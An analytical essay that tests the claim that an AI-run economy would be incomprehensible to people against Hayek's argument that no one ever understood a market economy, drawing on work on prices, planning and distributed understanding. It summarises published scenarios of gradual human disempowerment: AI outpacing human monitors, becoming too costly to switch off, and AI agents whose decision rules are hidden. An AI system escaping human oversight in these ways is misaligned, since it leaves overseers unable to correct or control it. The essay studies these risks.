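# Is an economy too complex for human understanding new with AI?

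## The claim that AI will make the economy incomprehensible, and Hayek's reply

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that as AI systems take over more of the buying, selling, hiring and planning, the economy may become too complex for any human to understand. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they compare people in such an economy to farmed cattle, which live inside an elaborate system that feeds and houses them but know nothing of the markets and contracts that settle what happens to them. A natural reply, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), is that nobody has ever understood a market economy, so AI would not take away an understanding that people once had.

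The warning about comprehension is part of a larger argument about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve human wants tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example through voting and consumer choice. The other reason, which they call implicit alignment, is that the systems run on human labour and thought, so they cannot work for long without people who are able and willing to take part. For example, a government that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to give them representation, but it would have little reason to do so if it relied mainly on taxes from AI profits. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the loss spreads from one system to the next, since companies can use their economic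 power to win policies that let them replace more people. The argument does not require any AI system to seek power, because ordinary competition already favours organisations that remove people from their decisions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar outcome. Most of the paper proposes a national security strategy for states based on deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, but a short passage describes how people might gradually lose control without a coup. In this scenario, firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind. AI speeds up commerce until managers who try to monitor the systems cannot follow it, and only more AI can keep up. Systems first used to write emails come to run supply chains that no person could manage. Switching them off becomes ruinously expensive, and people lose the skills they would need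 to take back control, becoming "passengers in an autonomous economy that eludes human management".

Both passages are conjectures about where present incentives lead. Kulveit and colleagues stress complexity, while Hendrycks and colleagues add speed and the decay of human skill. The difference matters for any reply from economic history. Markets have always been too complex for one mind to understand, but it is much less obvious that they were always too fast for the people trading in them, or that those people had lost the skills to do the work.

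### The claim and the reply, step by step

Reduced to its premises, the claim about comprehension runs as follows.

1. People can protect their interests in an economy only if they understand it.
2. An economy run by AI systems will be beyond their understanding.
3. So people will be unable to protect their interests in an economy run by AI systems.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Neither paper lays the argument out this way, and the opening premise is stronger than either paper needs. People can protect themselves in many ways that take little understanding. A worker who has no idea why the firm cut her wages can still quit, strike or vote. Implicit alignment doesn't depend on understanding either, since a mine owner needs miners whether or not they can explain the price of copper. So most of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would still hold if the comprehension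 claim were refuted, because an economy that people understood perfectly could still stop serving those who were no longer needed. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does treat comprehension as important. It proposes, among other remedies, requiring AI systems or their outputs to meet high standards of human understandability, so that people can continue to navigate law, institutions and science for themselves. A more defensible premise would be that understanding is one important means of self-protection, and that some of the other means depend on it.

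Hayek worked out his view of knowledge during the socialist calculation debate, a dispute over whether a central planner could allocate resources rationally without market prices. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs his argument in two parts. First, no single mind, including a planner's, ever has all the knowledge that rational allocation requires. Second, the price system lets people coordinate without any of them having an overview of the whole, provided that property law is settled and individuals are free to act. Hayek's own example was a shortage of tin; Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, uses car batteries. A battery maker needs to know what lithium costs but not how miners extract it, and a car maker needs to know little about battery engineering beyond the price that battery makers will accept. One can build a two-step reply from this argument.

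1. No one has ever understood a market economy.
2. People have fared well in market economies.
3. So incomprehension alone is no new harm.

Hayek's reply is an argument only against the idea that people must understand an economy to look after their interests in it. If people have done so well enough in economies that nobody understood, then they can do so again, and any danger in an AI-run economy must come from something else. The reply does not show that such an economy would be good for people, or even safe.

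Nobody appears to have published this reply to the disempowerment argument in quite these terms, so the version above is a reconstruction from Hayek's texts. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have come nearest. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, a June 2023 essay for The Economist, they took up an internet joke that likened large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to a shapeless monster from H.P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. They replied that markets and bureaucracies are much older systems of a similar kind. In his longer version, Farrell describes markets, bureaucracy and democracy as "practicably incomprehensible to individual human intelligence" and concludes that anyone who grasps this can stop worrying about the Singularity, the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence transforms human life. Shalizi thinks it has already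 happened, with the Industrial Revolution. They develop the comparison further in *AI as Social Technology*.

They were responding, though, to the fear that machines will rise up against their makers, and gradual disempowerment involves no uprising. Farrell also doesn't endorse the premise that people have fared well. He grants that modern life would be impossible without these systems, but he points out that they harmed people who lost their jobs to economic change or got stuck in bureaucratic processes that made no sense to them. A convinced Hayekian would say that the gains outweighed these harms. Farrell calls the systems both extraordinarily useful and monstrous, which supports the claim of "no new harm" less strongly than the reply requires.

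The economist Tyler Cowen answered *Gradual Disempowerment* directly by asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" His question is about control rather than understanding, and a person can have either without the other. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cowen's question and replies that no single body was ever in charge, but that the preferences and decisions of a great many people, with unequal influence, did most to shape what happened. In the future he fears, a corporation would no longer be subject to people who understand what is going on and can tell it what to do. The same argument, applied to understanding instead of control, is the simplest rejoinder to Hayek's reply.

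### Understanding the whole and understanding a part

Even if no one understands the whole economy, someone may understand each part of it. Suppose we reduce Farrell's example to three firms: a lithium mine, a battery maker and a car maker. Each manager understands their own firm's decisions and knows nothing of the other two firms. No one understands the whole economy, but someone understands every decision in it. If the battery maker then hands its purchasing and pricing to a system whose choices no person can account for, no one understands how one of the three firms buys and sets prices. "No one understands the economy" is true both before and after this change, so we can't use that statement to distinguish the two cases.

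Whole-system understanding is one person's or one body's grasp of how an entire economy fits together and why it does what it does. Distributed understanding is a state in which, for most decisions in an economy, someone understands the decision, though no one understands them all. Hayek's premise that no one understands every decision is compatible with distributed understanding.

So the reply could be accused of equivocating between two kinds of understanding. If its opening premise is about understanding the whole economy, then the prosperity of market economies shows only that people can do without that kind. It doesn't show that they can do without distributed understanding, unless some prosperous economies have lacked it. A Hayekian could answer that distributed understanding was never widespread, since so many business decisions rest on habit, hunch and imitation. Or she could grant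 that it was widespread but argue that prices produced the prosperity and distributed understanding contributed nothing. The definitions don't settle whether she is right.

Farrell himself gives a reason to take the charge seriously. One can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons behind it. With a large language model, one would have to trace biases in the training text, how the network weights its inputs, and the effects of later training, and he describes the weighting process as currently "effectively incomprehensible". On his account, then, markets and bureaucracies are incomprehensible as a whole, but a model can be incomprehensible even in a single decision.

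*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026), a working paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, turns this contrast into an economic theory. Brunnermeier argues that a group can understand what none of its members understands, as long as at least one member understands each part and institutions such as auditors, regulators and courts give the others good reason to rely on that member. He holds that AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with delegated authority, differ in kind from earlier innovations. An employee may hide facts or effort from an employer, but both would describe the situation in the same terms. With an AI agent, the decision rule itself is hidden, and it may be impossible to translate into human terms. Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario that regulators should prepare for, and he thinks the benefits of AI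 in finance probably outweigh the risks.

### What counts as understanding

The argument is easy to muddle because people can say "understand" when they mean something else, such as having information. Two bond traders may agree entirely on what moves interest rates and still expect different things from the next central-bank meeting, because each has seen different data. In Brunnermeier's terms, they share an understanding but differ in information. The reverse happened in Seoul in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators could see the whole board and knew all the rules, but they took the program's thirty-seventh move in the second game for a mistake because they did not understand it. They later worked out its logic, so an AI decision that people do not understand at first may not be permanently beyond them.

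Prediction is another. A trader who learned the business during a decades-long fall in interest rates might conclude that long-term bonds always pay, and be right every year until rates turned. Brunnermeier's definition of understanding excludes that trader. To understand something, for him, is to have a representation of it that gives an answer to a particular question which no deeper correct account would overturn. The question fixes three things: the quantity to work out, the range of changes under which the answer must still hold, and how much error is tolerable. If M is the representation, M′ any correct and more detailed one, i any change within the range and ε the tolerable error, then M amounts to understanding when the two answers always stay within ε of each other:

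|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

The bond trader passes this test when asked what will happen if rates keep falling, but not when asked what will happen if they rise.

Because the test is relative to a question, it does not require complete knowledge. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but a scientific account of how it works came only in 1971. In the meantime, doctors understood it well enough to prescribe it, since its effects were stable and trials could check them. A defender of AI in the economy may ask why an opaque purchasing system is any different. Brunnermeier's answer is that a drug does not adapt to the people who use it, whereas an AI agent may change its behaviour when prompts, training or oversight change, so its past results are a poorer guide. Testing would show how far that is true of a given system, and a narrow, stable one might pass.

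Finally, skill is the ability to do something well, whether or not you can explain why it works. An experienced buyer may pick reliable suppliers for thirty years without being able to say what she notices about them. Much of what Farrell, following Hayek, calls "tacit knowledge" is of this sort. The buyer's case is awkward for both sides. If she counts as understanding her decisions, distributed understanding was common before AI, but the standard is low enough that some AI systems' operators might meet it too. If she doesn't, there was less distributed understanding to lose.

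Each of the sections below bears on a particular premise.

| Section | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Why no one has ever understood a whole economy | The reply's premise that no one has ever understood a market economy, taken as a statement about the whole |
| Understanding spread among many people before AI | Whether that premise is also true of the parts |
| How far AI is removing people's understanding of their own part | The claim's premise that an AI-run economy will be beyond people's understanding |
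| Whether markets work when the traders do not understand | The reply's premise that people have fared well, and whether prices alone explain it |
| Whether an economy can be explained when someone asks | Whether "beyond understanding" holds even for a person who seeks an explanation |
| What local knowledge earns for the people who hold it | The claim's premise that people need understanding to protect their interests, as it bears on income |
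| Correcting and accepting an economy one does not understand | The need for understanding again, as it bears on fixing errors and consenting to outcomes |
| What is new and what is not | The reply's conclusion that incomprehension is no new harm |

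## Why no one has ever understood a whole economy

The Hayekian reply starts from the premise that no one has ever understood a market economy. If this means understanding the whole system, the premise rests on Hayek's account of where economic knowledge lies, and later mathematical work on markets and planning supports it. But economists do understand a good deal about how markets work in general.

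### Prices and the shortage of tin

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one ever knows every resource in the economy, every technique and everyone's wants, because these facts exist only as incomplete and sometimes contradictory pieces of knowledge that separate people hold. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent may know about little except temporary opportunities. If one person did know all the facts, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic.

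Hayek thought people could not simply send all this knowledge to a central office. Statisticians have to group items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine whether a particular buyer can use an item. Circumstances also keep changing. If a supplier fails to deliver in the morning, someone may have to find another by the afternoon, and the person on the spot is best placed to do it.

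But the person on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, and prices make up for this. Hayek asks readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The few people who know what has happened change their plans, and the price rises. Other users see only that tin costs more, so they use less of it or switch to a substitute. This raises the substitute's price, so its users cut back too, and the effect spreads to substitutes for the substitute and to the goods made from all of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why it is scarce. Hayek compares people who watch prices in this way to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

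Hayek grants that these adjustments are never perfect, that they work less well when prices are rigid, and that news spreads only because what traders know overlaps. Even so, he thinks the system is valuable partly because it works without people knowing the causes. People "stumbled upon" the price system rather than designing it, and it lets them use far more knowledge than one mind could hold. If he is right, an economy simple enough for one person to understand could not use most of that knowledge.

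Hayek was writing in 1945, late in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that a complex society could not do without market prices, and some socialists had since accepted that they needed prices of some kind. The Polish economist Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner worked out a form of socialism in which a central planning board would set prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and cutting the price of anything that piled up. The managers of state firms would then decide what to produce at those prices. The board could adjust prices without knowing why anything had run short. Lange and Hayek disagreed about who should set prices, but neither man's scheme required anyone to understand the whole economy.

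The tin users lack news of a distant event, but people also lack one another's skills. The best-known illustration is *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay by the American free-market campaigner Leonard Read. Its narrator is an ordinary pencil, which claims that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make it. Read adds that Americans were producing about one and a half billion pencils a year. A pencil consists of wood, lacquer, printed labelling, graphite, a bit of metal and an eraser, each with its own suppliers, who depend on other suppliers.

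Whether Read is right that nobody knows how to make a pencil depends on what counts as knowing how. A hobbyist with a workshop could probably make one from wood, glue and a stick of graphite from a shop. But nobody could start with trees and ore and make the saws, lacquer and rubber as well. Read is right in this stricter sense, and if his claim holds for a pencil, it must hold for an economy. But his example doesn't suggest that there is any step nobody understands.

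### How few numbers a market needs

Hayek stressed how little each participant needs to know, and economists later formalized this point. In *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, Jordan (1982) credits the path-breaking work to Leonid Hurwicz and to Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, and proves a further theorem.

In this economy, K traders exchange L goods that they already have, and nobody produces anything. Each trader knows only their own holdings and tastes. To settle who gets what, the traders need to agree on a message, which can be pictured as a list of numbers on a public noticeboard. Each trader checks the message against their own holdings and tastes and either accepts or rejects it. Once everyone accepts the same message, it determines the trades. Jordan uses the following terms for this arrangement.

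- It is informationally decentralised if each trader can do this check without knowing anything about the others' holdings or tastes.
- It is nonwasteful if no rearrangement of the goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.
- It is noncoercive if nobody ends up with goods that they like less than those they started with.

The size of the message is the number of independent numbers in it.

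In a competitive market, the message consists of the prices and everyone's trades. A trader accepts it if the trades listed for them are the best they can afford at those prices. Some of these numbers follow from the others, so we don't need to count them all. Only relative prices matter, so L goods need L − 1 prices. Each trader's sales must pay for their purchases, so anyone who knows the prices and L − 1 of a person's trades can work out the remaining one. And since one person's purchase is another's sale, the last trader's trades follow from everybody else's. The total is

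(L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1) = K(L − 1)

An economy with 1,000 traders and 100 goods has 99 relative prices and 999 × 99 = 98,901 quantities, or 99,000 numbers altogether. Each trader has to look only at the prices and their own trades.

Theorists building on the work of Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter proved that, under some technical conditions, no informationally decentralised arrangement can always avoid waste with a smaller message than a competitive market uses. Jordan proves that the competitive market is the only such arrangement that uses the smallest possible message and is also noncoercive. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result about the minimum message to economies with production, as long as the technology is convex, which rules out economies of scale.

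The market's advantage depends on what it is compared with. Jordan examines a rival arrangement that maximises a particular measure of total welfare, and finds that it needs KL numbers, which in our example is 100,000, only about 1 per cent more than the market needs. A planner who gathered all the facts in one place would have to collect 200,000 numbers in the simplest version of Jordan's model, because 100 numbers describe each trader's holdings and another 100 describe their tastes. Real people's tastes don't fit so simple a formula. Once the model allows for more general tastes, no finite list of numbers could describe them all, but the market's message is still 99,000 numbers long.

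These results support Hayek's view that trade can work well without anyone understanding the whole system, at least in a simplified economy. But they assume that traders understand their own part, meaning that each knows their own holdings and tastes and can tell which trades are best for them. The model also counts only the numbers traders need to check a proposed set of prices and trades, and finding the right prices is a separate problem.

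### The work of computing a plan

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. For some problems the growth is moderate, so a faster computer helps a great deal. For others, every known method can take so long on large cases that no foreseeable computer would finish.

Shalizi, the statistician who co-wrote the shoggoth essay, applied this idea to central planning in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He was responding to *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet mathematicians and economists who hoped to plan their economy by computer. One of its characters is Leonid Kantorovich, who pioneered linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of activities when resources are limited and output rises in proportion to inputs. Shalizi asks how long it would take to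 solve Kantorovich's problem for the whole Soviet economy.

The economist Alec Nove put the number of identifiably different Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing and size of brown shoe separately. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a linear programming problem with about that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously calls it one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 locations, the 12 million variables become 12 billion. The best known algorithms are guaranteed only to keep the number of steps from growing faster than roughly n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. At that rate, 1,000 times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long, which turns one second into roughly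 a thousand years for a single plan.

Shalizi argues that, as far as anyone knows, computing the best prices and leaving people to trade at them, much as Lange proposed, is as hard as computing the best plan. The problem is harder still outside the simple case in which everything is proportional. If people want goods only in fixed proportions, such as one left shoe for every right shoe, then finding equilibrium prices (prices at which supply matches demand for every good) is in general as hard as a whole family of problems for which no one knows a fast method. Fixed costs also make planning harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs about the same however few people are on it, and there is no general fast method for finding the best plan when many activities are like that.

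Markets can't get around the mathematics either, because the people and machines in them can't quickly solve a problem that no method can solve quickly. Traders therefore don't compute the whole economy any more than central planners do. The economist Robert Axtell has shown that trade between pairs of people can approach equilibrium prices much faster than any known central method. But Shalizi notes that the outcome depends on the path the trading took and has other features that are hard to control. Real markets probably reach something rougher than the textbook equilibrium, as Hayek had already conceded.

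Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years dates from 2012 and relies on a worst-case guarantee for one family of algorithms, so better methods might shorten the time a great deal, especially if the planning problem has some special structure. He doubts that the problem splits neatly into smaller ones, since every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour.

Even if planners could get an answer instantly, they would still need accurate facts about every factory, and factory managers have reasons to lie. They would also need to decide how much each good is worth compared with every other good. Shalizi thinks a single planner would have to make up most of these relative values, and that citizens could vote only on a summary of a plan, leaving officials to fill in details that depend just as much on value judgments.

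More basically, a faster computer would not refute Hayek's premise, because a planner could receive a list of 12 billion quantities without understanding why it contained those quantities and not others. If AI systems one day made central planning feasible, Shalizi's estimate would be wrong, but understanding of the whole economy would be as rare as before.

Firms plan all the time, on a smaller scale than a national planner would, and they have the advantage that profit gives them a definite aim. Shalizi borrows an image from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people are employees and work under instructions. Shalizi therefore thinks that enthusiasts for markets overrate prices, and he calls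 the conditions under which a price is all a decision-maker needs to know "so extreme as to be absurd". This is a serious objection to the idea that prices do all the coordinating, but it doesn't refute the premise that no one has ever understood a whole economy, since even the head of a very large firm is in charge of only one green area.

### What economists do understand

People can still understand an economy in part. Hayek himself claimed to know how the price system works, and his tin example relies on that knowledge. In *The theory of complex phenomena*, Hayek (1964) argued that in economics and other sciences of complex phenomena, researchers can explain the principle on which something works and predict patterns, but can't explain or predict the details. An economist who hears that a large tin mine has flooded can predict that tin will become more expensive and that some users will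 switch to other materials. She can't predict which canning firm will switch or what tin will cost in October.

Hayek's idea is more than an excuse for economists' bad forecasts. An introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena* compares the idea with chaos theory, which grew out of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work at about the same time. Lorenz found that in some systems two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Mathematicians can still work out a lot about these systems, including when they will shift from orderly to disorderly behaviour.

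Brunnermeier's test judges understanding relative to a question, and by that test economists do understand an economy when the question is coarse enough. It is more accurate, then, to say that no one has ever understood a whole economy in detail. Even the coarse understanding is uncertain. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek attacked the theory that governments can ensure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He admitted that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence, but he still thought it "fundamentally false" because economists can measure only some of the things that matter. Many economists would disagree with him about unemployment, but if experts can argue for decades about something so central, their coarse understanding is limited too.

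We can only conjecture whether that general understanding would survive if AI systems did most of the trading, because there has been no such economy to study. But some economic principles don't depend on who the traders are. If there is less tin, people and machines together must use less of it, and a buyer with a limited budget can't buy everything. So a flooded tin mine would presumably still raise the price of tin.

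Other regularities come from the way people behave. Economists know something about how long shops leave their prices alone, how workers respond to a pay cut and when depositors panic. They learned this by watching people, asking them and sometimes imagining themselves in the same position. It's unclear how much of it would apply to AI traders. Hayek argued in a 1964 paper that statistics about a population of computers can't teach us much unless we also know the programs they run. Even having the program may not help much with AI systems that learned their behaviour in training, since people can't easily read the reasons for a decision from it.

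In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall finds two obstacles in Hayek's account of complex phenomena. The data problem is that researchers can't hope to gather all the facts a full explanation would need, and the theory problem lies in their models. AI trading could ease the data problem, because firms can record everything a system does and run the same system again under different conditions, which no one can do with a human trader. The theory problem could get worse, since a model of how one generation of AI systems behaves may fail when developers release the next. Economists would probably keep the principles that follow from scarcity and lose confidence in many of the finer patterns, at least until they had studied the new traders for some time.

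### AI as one more impersonal system

Shalizi expressed the ideas behind the shoggoth comparison before chatbots became popular. At the end of his essay on Soviet planning, he writes that each of us faces the market as an alien force, and that a bureaucracy or even a democracy can feel just as cold. He sees no prospect of replacing these "alien powers" with arrangements that everyone can understand. He thinks people can instead find the particular ways these powers hurt them, and use one power to check another.

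*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi et al., 2025) develops the comparison, noting that markets, states and democracies have long relied on summaries that leave out most of what they summarise. A price summarises the costs and uses of a good, an election result summarises voters' opinions, and gross domestic product summarises a country's output. In the paper's view, a large AI model does something similar for the enormous body of text and images that people have produced. *AI as Social Technology* calls such summaries "coarse-grainings".

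Farrell and colleagues don't mean the comparison to be reassuring, and someone could accept their history and still fear what AI will do to the economy. They argue that before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. They also stress that people worked hard to create the institutions that keep older systems in check, such as deposit insurance and securities regulators.

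The comparison also has limits. Farrell and colleagues discuss models that people use to get information, and they set aside hypothetical systems that would be more like intelligent agents. They add that prices and election results depend on the knowledge and decisions of individual people, and that social technologies would be useless without the human ability to observe a changing world and form new goals. The tin market may be beyond anyone's understanding, but it has always depended on people's decisions. An AI system that places orders for a firm without asking anyone is at least a step toward the kind of agent Farrell and colleagues set aside.

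Hayek's premise is true of the whole economy. But it would stay true even if no one understood the separate decisions, as with the battery maker that hands over its purchasing, so we can't infer from it how many of those decisions people have understood.

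## Understanding spread among many people before AI

Hayek writes that a market behaves as one whole because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". The overlap he describes is mostly in information about prices and supplies, which people can pass along without understanding much, so his remark is weaker evidence than it seems that people between them understood many of the separate decisions.

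### What the person on the spot knows

Henderson (2024) writes in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"* that economists who draw on Hayek often call this dispersed information "local knowledge". Hayek's examples include knowing that a machine is standing idle, that someone's skill could be put to better use, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when deliveries stop. A person can know these facts without understanding any related decision. A night cleaner may know that a machine stands idle every Thursday but not why the firm doesn't hire it out.

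Henderson describes a repairman's visit to look at a dishwasher that left streaks on the dishes. The minimum charge was $69.95, and within five minutes the repairman told him to use powder instead of liquid detergent. Henderson was annoyed until he remembered Hayek and saw that he had paid for valuable practical knowledge. The advice would have been just as useful if the repairman had known only that customers who switch to powder usually stop complaining.

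Local knowledge is weaker than understanding, but understanding a decision doesn't require knowing everything that led to it either. A manager who switches from canvas bags to paper ones because canvas has become more expensive may not know why the price rose, any more than Hayek's tin users did. She still understands her own decision, because she can say what she decided, why, and what would have changed her mind. To explain the price rise, she would have to understand other people's decisions.

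Hayek also thought managers had to work hard at such decisions. He described keeping costs down as a constant struggle, and said it was common business experience that firms with the same equipment could have very different costs. If he is right, someone has to make judgements in a factory every day, even after engineers have designed it. That is some reason to think people understood many of these decisions, although a manager can also keep costs down by habit.

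### Scientists who can judge their neighbours' work

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi asks how scientists coordinate their work when nobody directs it. He compares them to people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of those pieces will fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, because each piece that someone fits shows the others what they can do next. Scientists adjust to each other's published results in this way, and Polanyi thinks the market is a special case of the same mutual adjustment, in which traders respond to prices.

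But scientists also have to decide which results to believe, and Polanyi points out that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science. He argues that scientists can usually judge work in the areas next to their own. An astronomer can't assess a medical trial, but she can assess some physics, and some physicists can assess some chemistry. Chains of these "overlapping neighbourhoods" connect astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion is therefore spread in thousands of fragments among scientists, each of whom accepts most of it at second hand.

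Polanyi gives the example of experiments Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which appeared to show that hydrogen atoms could pass surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Polanyi says the finding, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked couldn't find a fault in the experiment, but none believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. He concludes that they missed nothing by ignoring it. They knew enough about the subject to suspect an error they couldn't locate. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work in the same way, and he accepts this as a consequence of keeping out cranks.

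Most markets probably have less overlap of this kind. Scientists publish their methods and arguments, whereas a supplier usually quotes a price without explaining it, and may want to keep the reasoning from competitors. People in business learn about their neighbours' work in other ways, such as inspecting deliveries, talking to suppliers or changing jobs. Hayek's price system doesn't require this knowledge, since a buyer can respond to a higher price without being able to tell whether the seller has made a mistake.

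### Coverage and overlap

We can now define distributed understanding more exactly. Someone understands a decision if they can say what it was, why it was made and what would have changed it. Coverage is the share of decisions that at least one person understands:

coverage = decisions that someone understands ÷ all decisions

Two decisions are neighbours if the result of one feeds directly into the other. Overlap is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the people who decide understand enough of each other's work to notice an error:

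overlap = neighbouring pairs that can check each other ÷ all neighbouring pairs

An economy has distributed understanding if its coverage is more than half. Overlap measures how well the pieces of understanding connect. If everyone knew their own job perfectly and nothing about anyone else's, coverage would be complete and overlap would be zero.

Both measures are crude, because they give a bank's decision to stop lending the same weight as an order for envelopes. Nobody appears to have calculated either for a real economy, so the following example is invented. It simplifies making a bag of coffee to a chain of ten decisions.

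| | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmer | When to pick the coffee |
| 2 | Mill manager | How long to dry the beans |
| 3 | Exporter's buyer | Which lots of beans to buy |
| 4 | Shipping agent | Which ship to book |
| 5 | Importer | How much to order |
| 6 | Warehouse manager | Which lots to send out first |
| 7 | Roaster | Which beans to blend |
| 8 | Production planner | How many bags to fill |
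| 9 | Supermarket buyer | Which brands to stock |
| 10 | Shop manager | How many bags to put on the shelf |

Suppose everyone understands their own decision and enough of the neighbouring ones to notice an error. For example, the exporter's buyer can taste when the mill has dried a batch too quickly, and the mill manager knows enough about buying to object when the exporter rejects good beans. Coverage is then 10 out of 10, and all 9 links between neighbours are intact.

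If the exporter, the warehouse and the supermarket hand decisions 3, 6 and 9 to AI systems whose choices nobody can explain, coverage falls to 7 out of 10, and the chain still has distributed understanding by the definition above. But each of the three systems has a person on either side, so each system breaks two links, and overlap falls from 9 out of 9 to 3 out of 9. The only pairs who can still check each other are the farmer and the mill manager, the shipping agent and the importer, and the roaster and the production planner. If the exporter's system rejects the mill's beans, nobody at the exporter can tell the mill manager why.

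The example is a worst case, because no other choice of three decisions breaks more links. If AI systems took over decisions 4, 5 and 6 instead, five links would survive, and if they took over the last three, six would. On average, over every possible choice of three, 4.2 links survive. In a very long chain where people still understand a random share c of the decisions, about c² of the links survive. That is 49 per cent of the links at 70 per cent coverage and 25 per cent at 50 per cent coverage. Overlap therefore falls much faster than coverage unless the handovers are close together, as they might be if one company automated several steps in a row.

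Less overlap doesn't necessarily mean more errors get through. The roaster can still smell stale beans, whether a person or a system sent them, and the warehouse system might track each lot's age better than the manager did. Overlap measures only how well people can check one another, so when it falls, they have to rely more on the systems to find mistakes, or wait until they show up in the coffee.

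### Relying on someone who knows

The coffee chain depends on trust even when all its links are intact. The shop manager can't check how the mill dried the beans and has to rely on others who can. The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains when such reliance is reasonable. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to think A has looked into the matter properly. Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe the claim, even if B could never follow the evidence. Otherwise most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational, since nobody could check it all.

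B's reasons, however, only support the belief that A knows what A is talking about. They add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. C may rely on B, who relies on A, and such a chain can be any length, but Hardwig says that it must end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. It took about 50 person-years to make the equipment and improve the accelerator, and about 50 more to collect the data. Five groups then sorted through more than two million pictures to find 47 events in which a short-lived "charmed" particle appeared. Hardwig writes that many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might require.

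Hardwig sees two ways in which the published result could count as known. Individuals may know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or the group may know something that no member knows. He suggests that group knowledge may be easier to accept, because it preserves the principle that whoever knows a thing must understand it and have evidence for it. On either view, the physics team is a good example of distributed understanding, because no one could account for the whole paper, but presumably each part had someone who could account for it.

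Hardwig's distinction also helps to explain what the exporter in the coffee example loses. Suppose an employee supervises the purchasing system and trusts it because its purchases have been profitable for a year. Her reasons are good, but like B's, they concern the system's reliability and not what was good or bad about a particular lot of beans. People who relied on the exporter used to rely in the end on a buyer who could explain the choice, and now they rely on a record of past results. That record is evidence, as it was for aspirin, but the supervisor can't use it to tell the mill manager what to do differently next time, so she doesn't understand the purchase in the sense that coverage requires.

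Hardwig was writing about people, so his argument doesn't settle whether an AI system could have the evidence itself and take A's place. He says that laypeople can spot only the more obvious frauds and incompetents, but an expert's peers can test the expert's arguments, and he expects them to notice when a colleague is biased or dishonest. They can do this because their knowledge overlaps with the expert's. If nobody could follow the system's reasons, it would have no human peers, and people would have to use other systems to check it.

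### How thin was the understanding?

A sceptic will say the coffee example assumes too much by starting with perfect coverage and overlap. Hayek himself says that people guided by prices "usually do not know why" they do what they do. He adds that we constantly use formulas, symbols and rules whose meaning we don't understand, and quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them.

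Coverage can be high even when people don't know why a price has changed, as with the canvas bags. Rules are more of a problem, because people can follow them without knowing the reasons behind them. A clerk might order more paper whenever fewer than 200 boxes are left, because a manager who has since retired chose that number. The clerk can say what he decided and what would have changed his decision, but the only reason he can give is that this is the rule. A great many decisions must have been like this before anyone used AI.

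#### Better wheels without better explanations

Experiments suggest that people can also improve a technique without understanding it. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes one such experiment. Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and other researchers asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on the starting position of the wheel's centre of mass.

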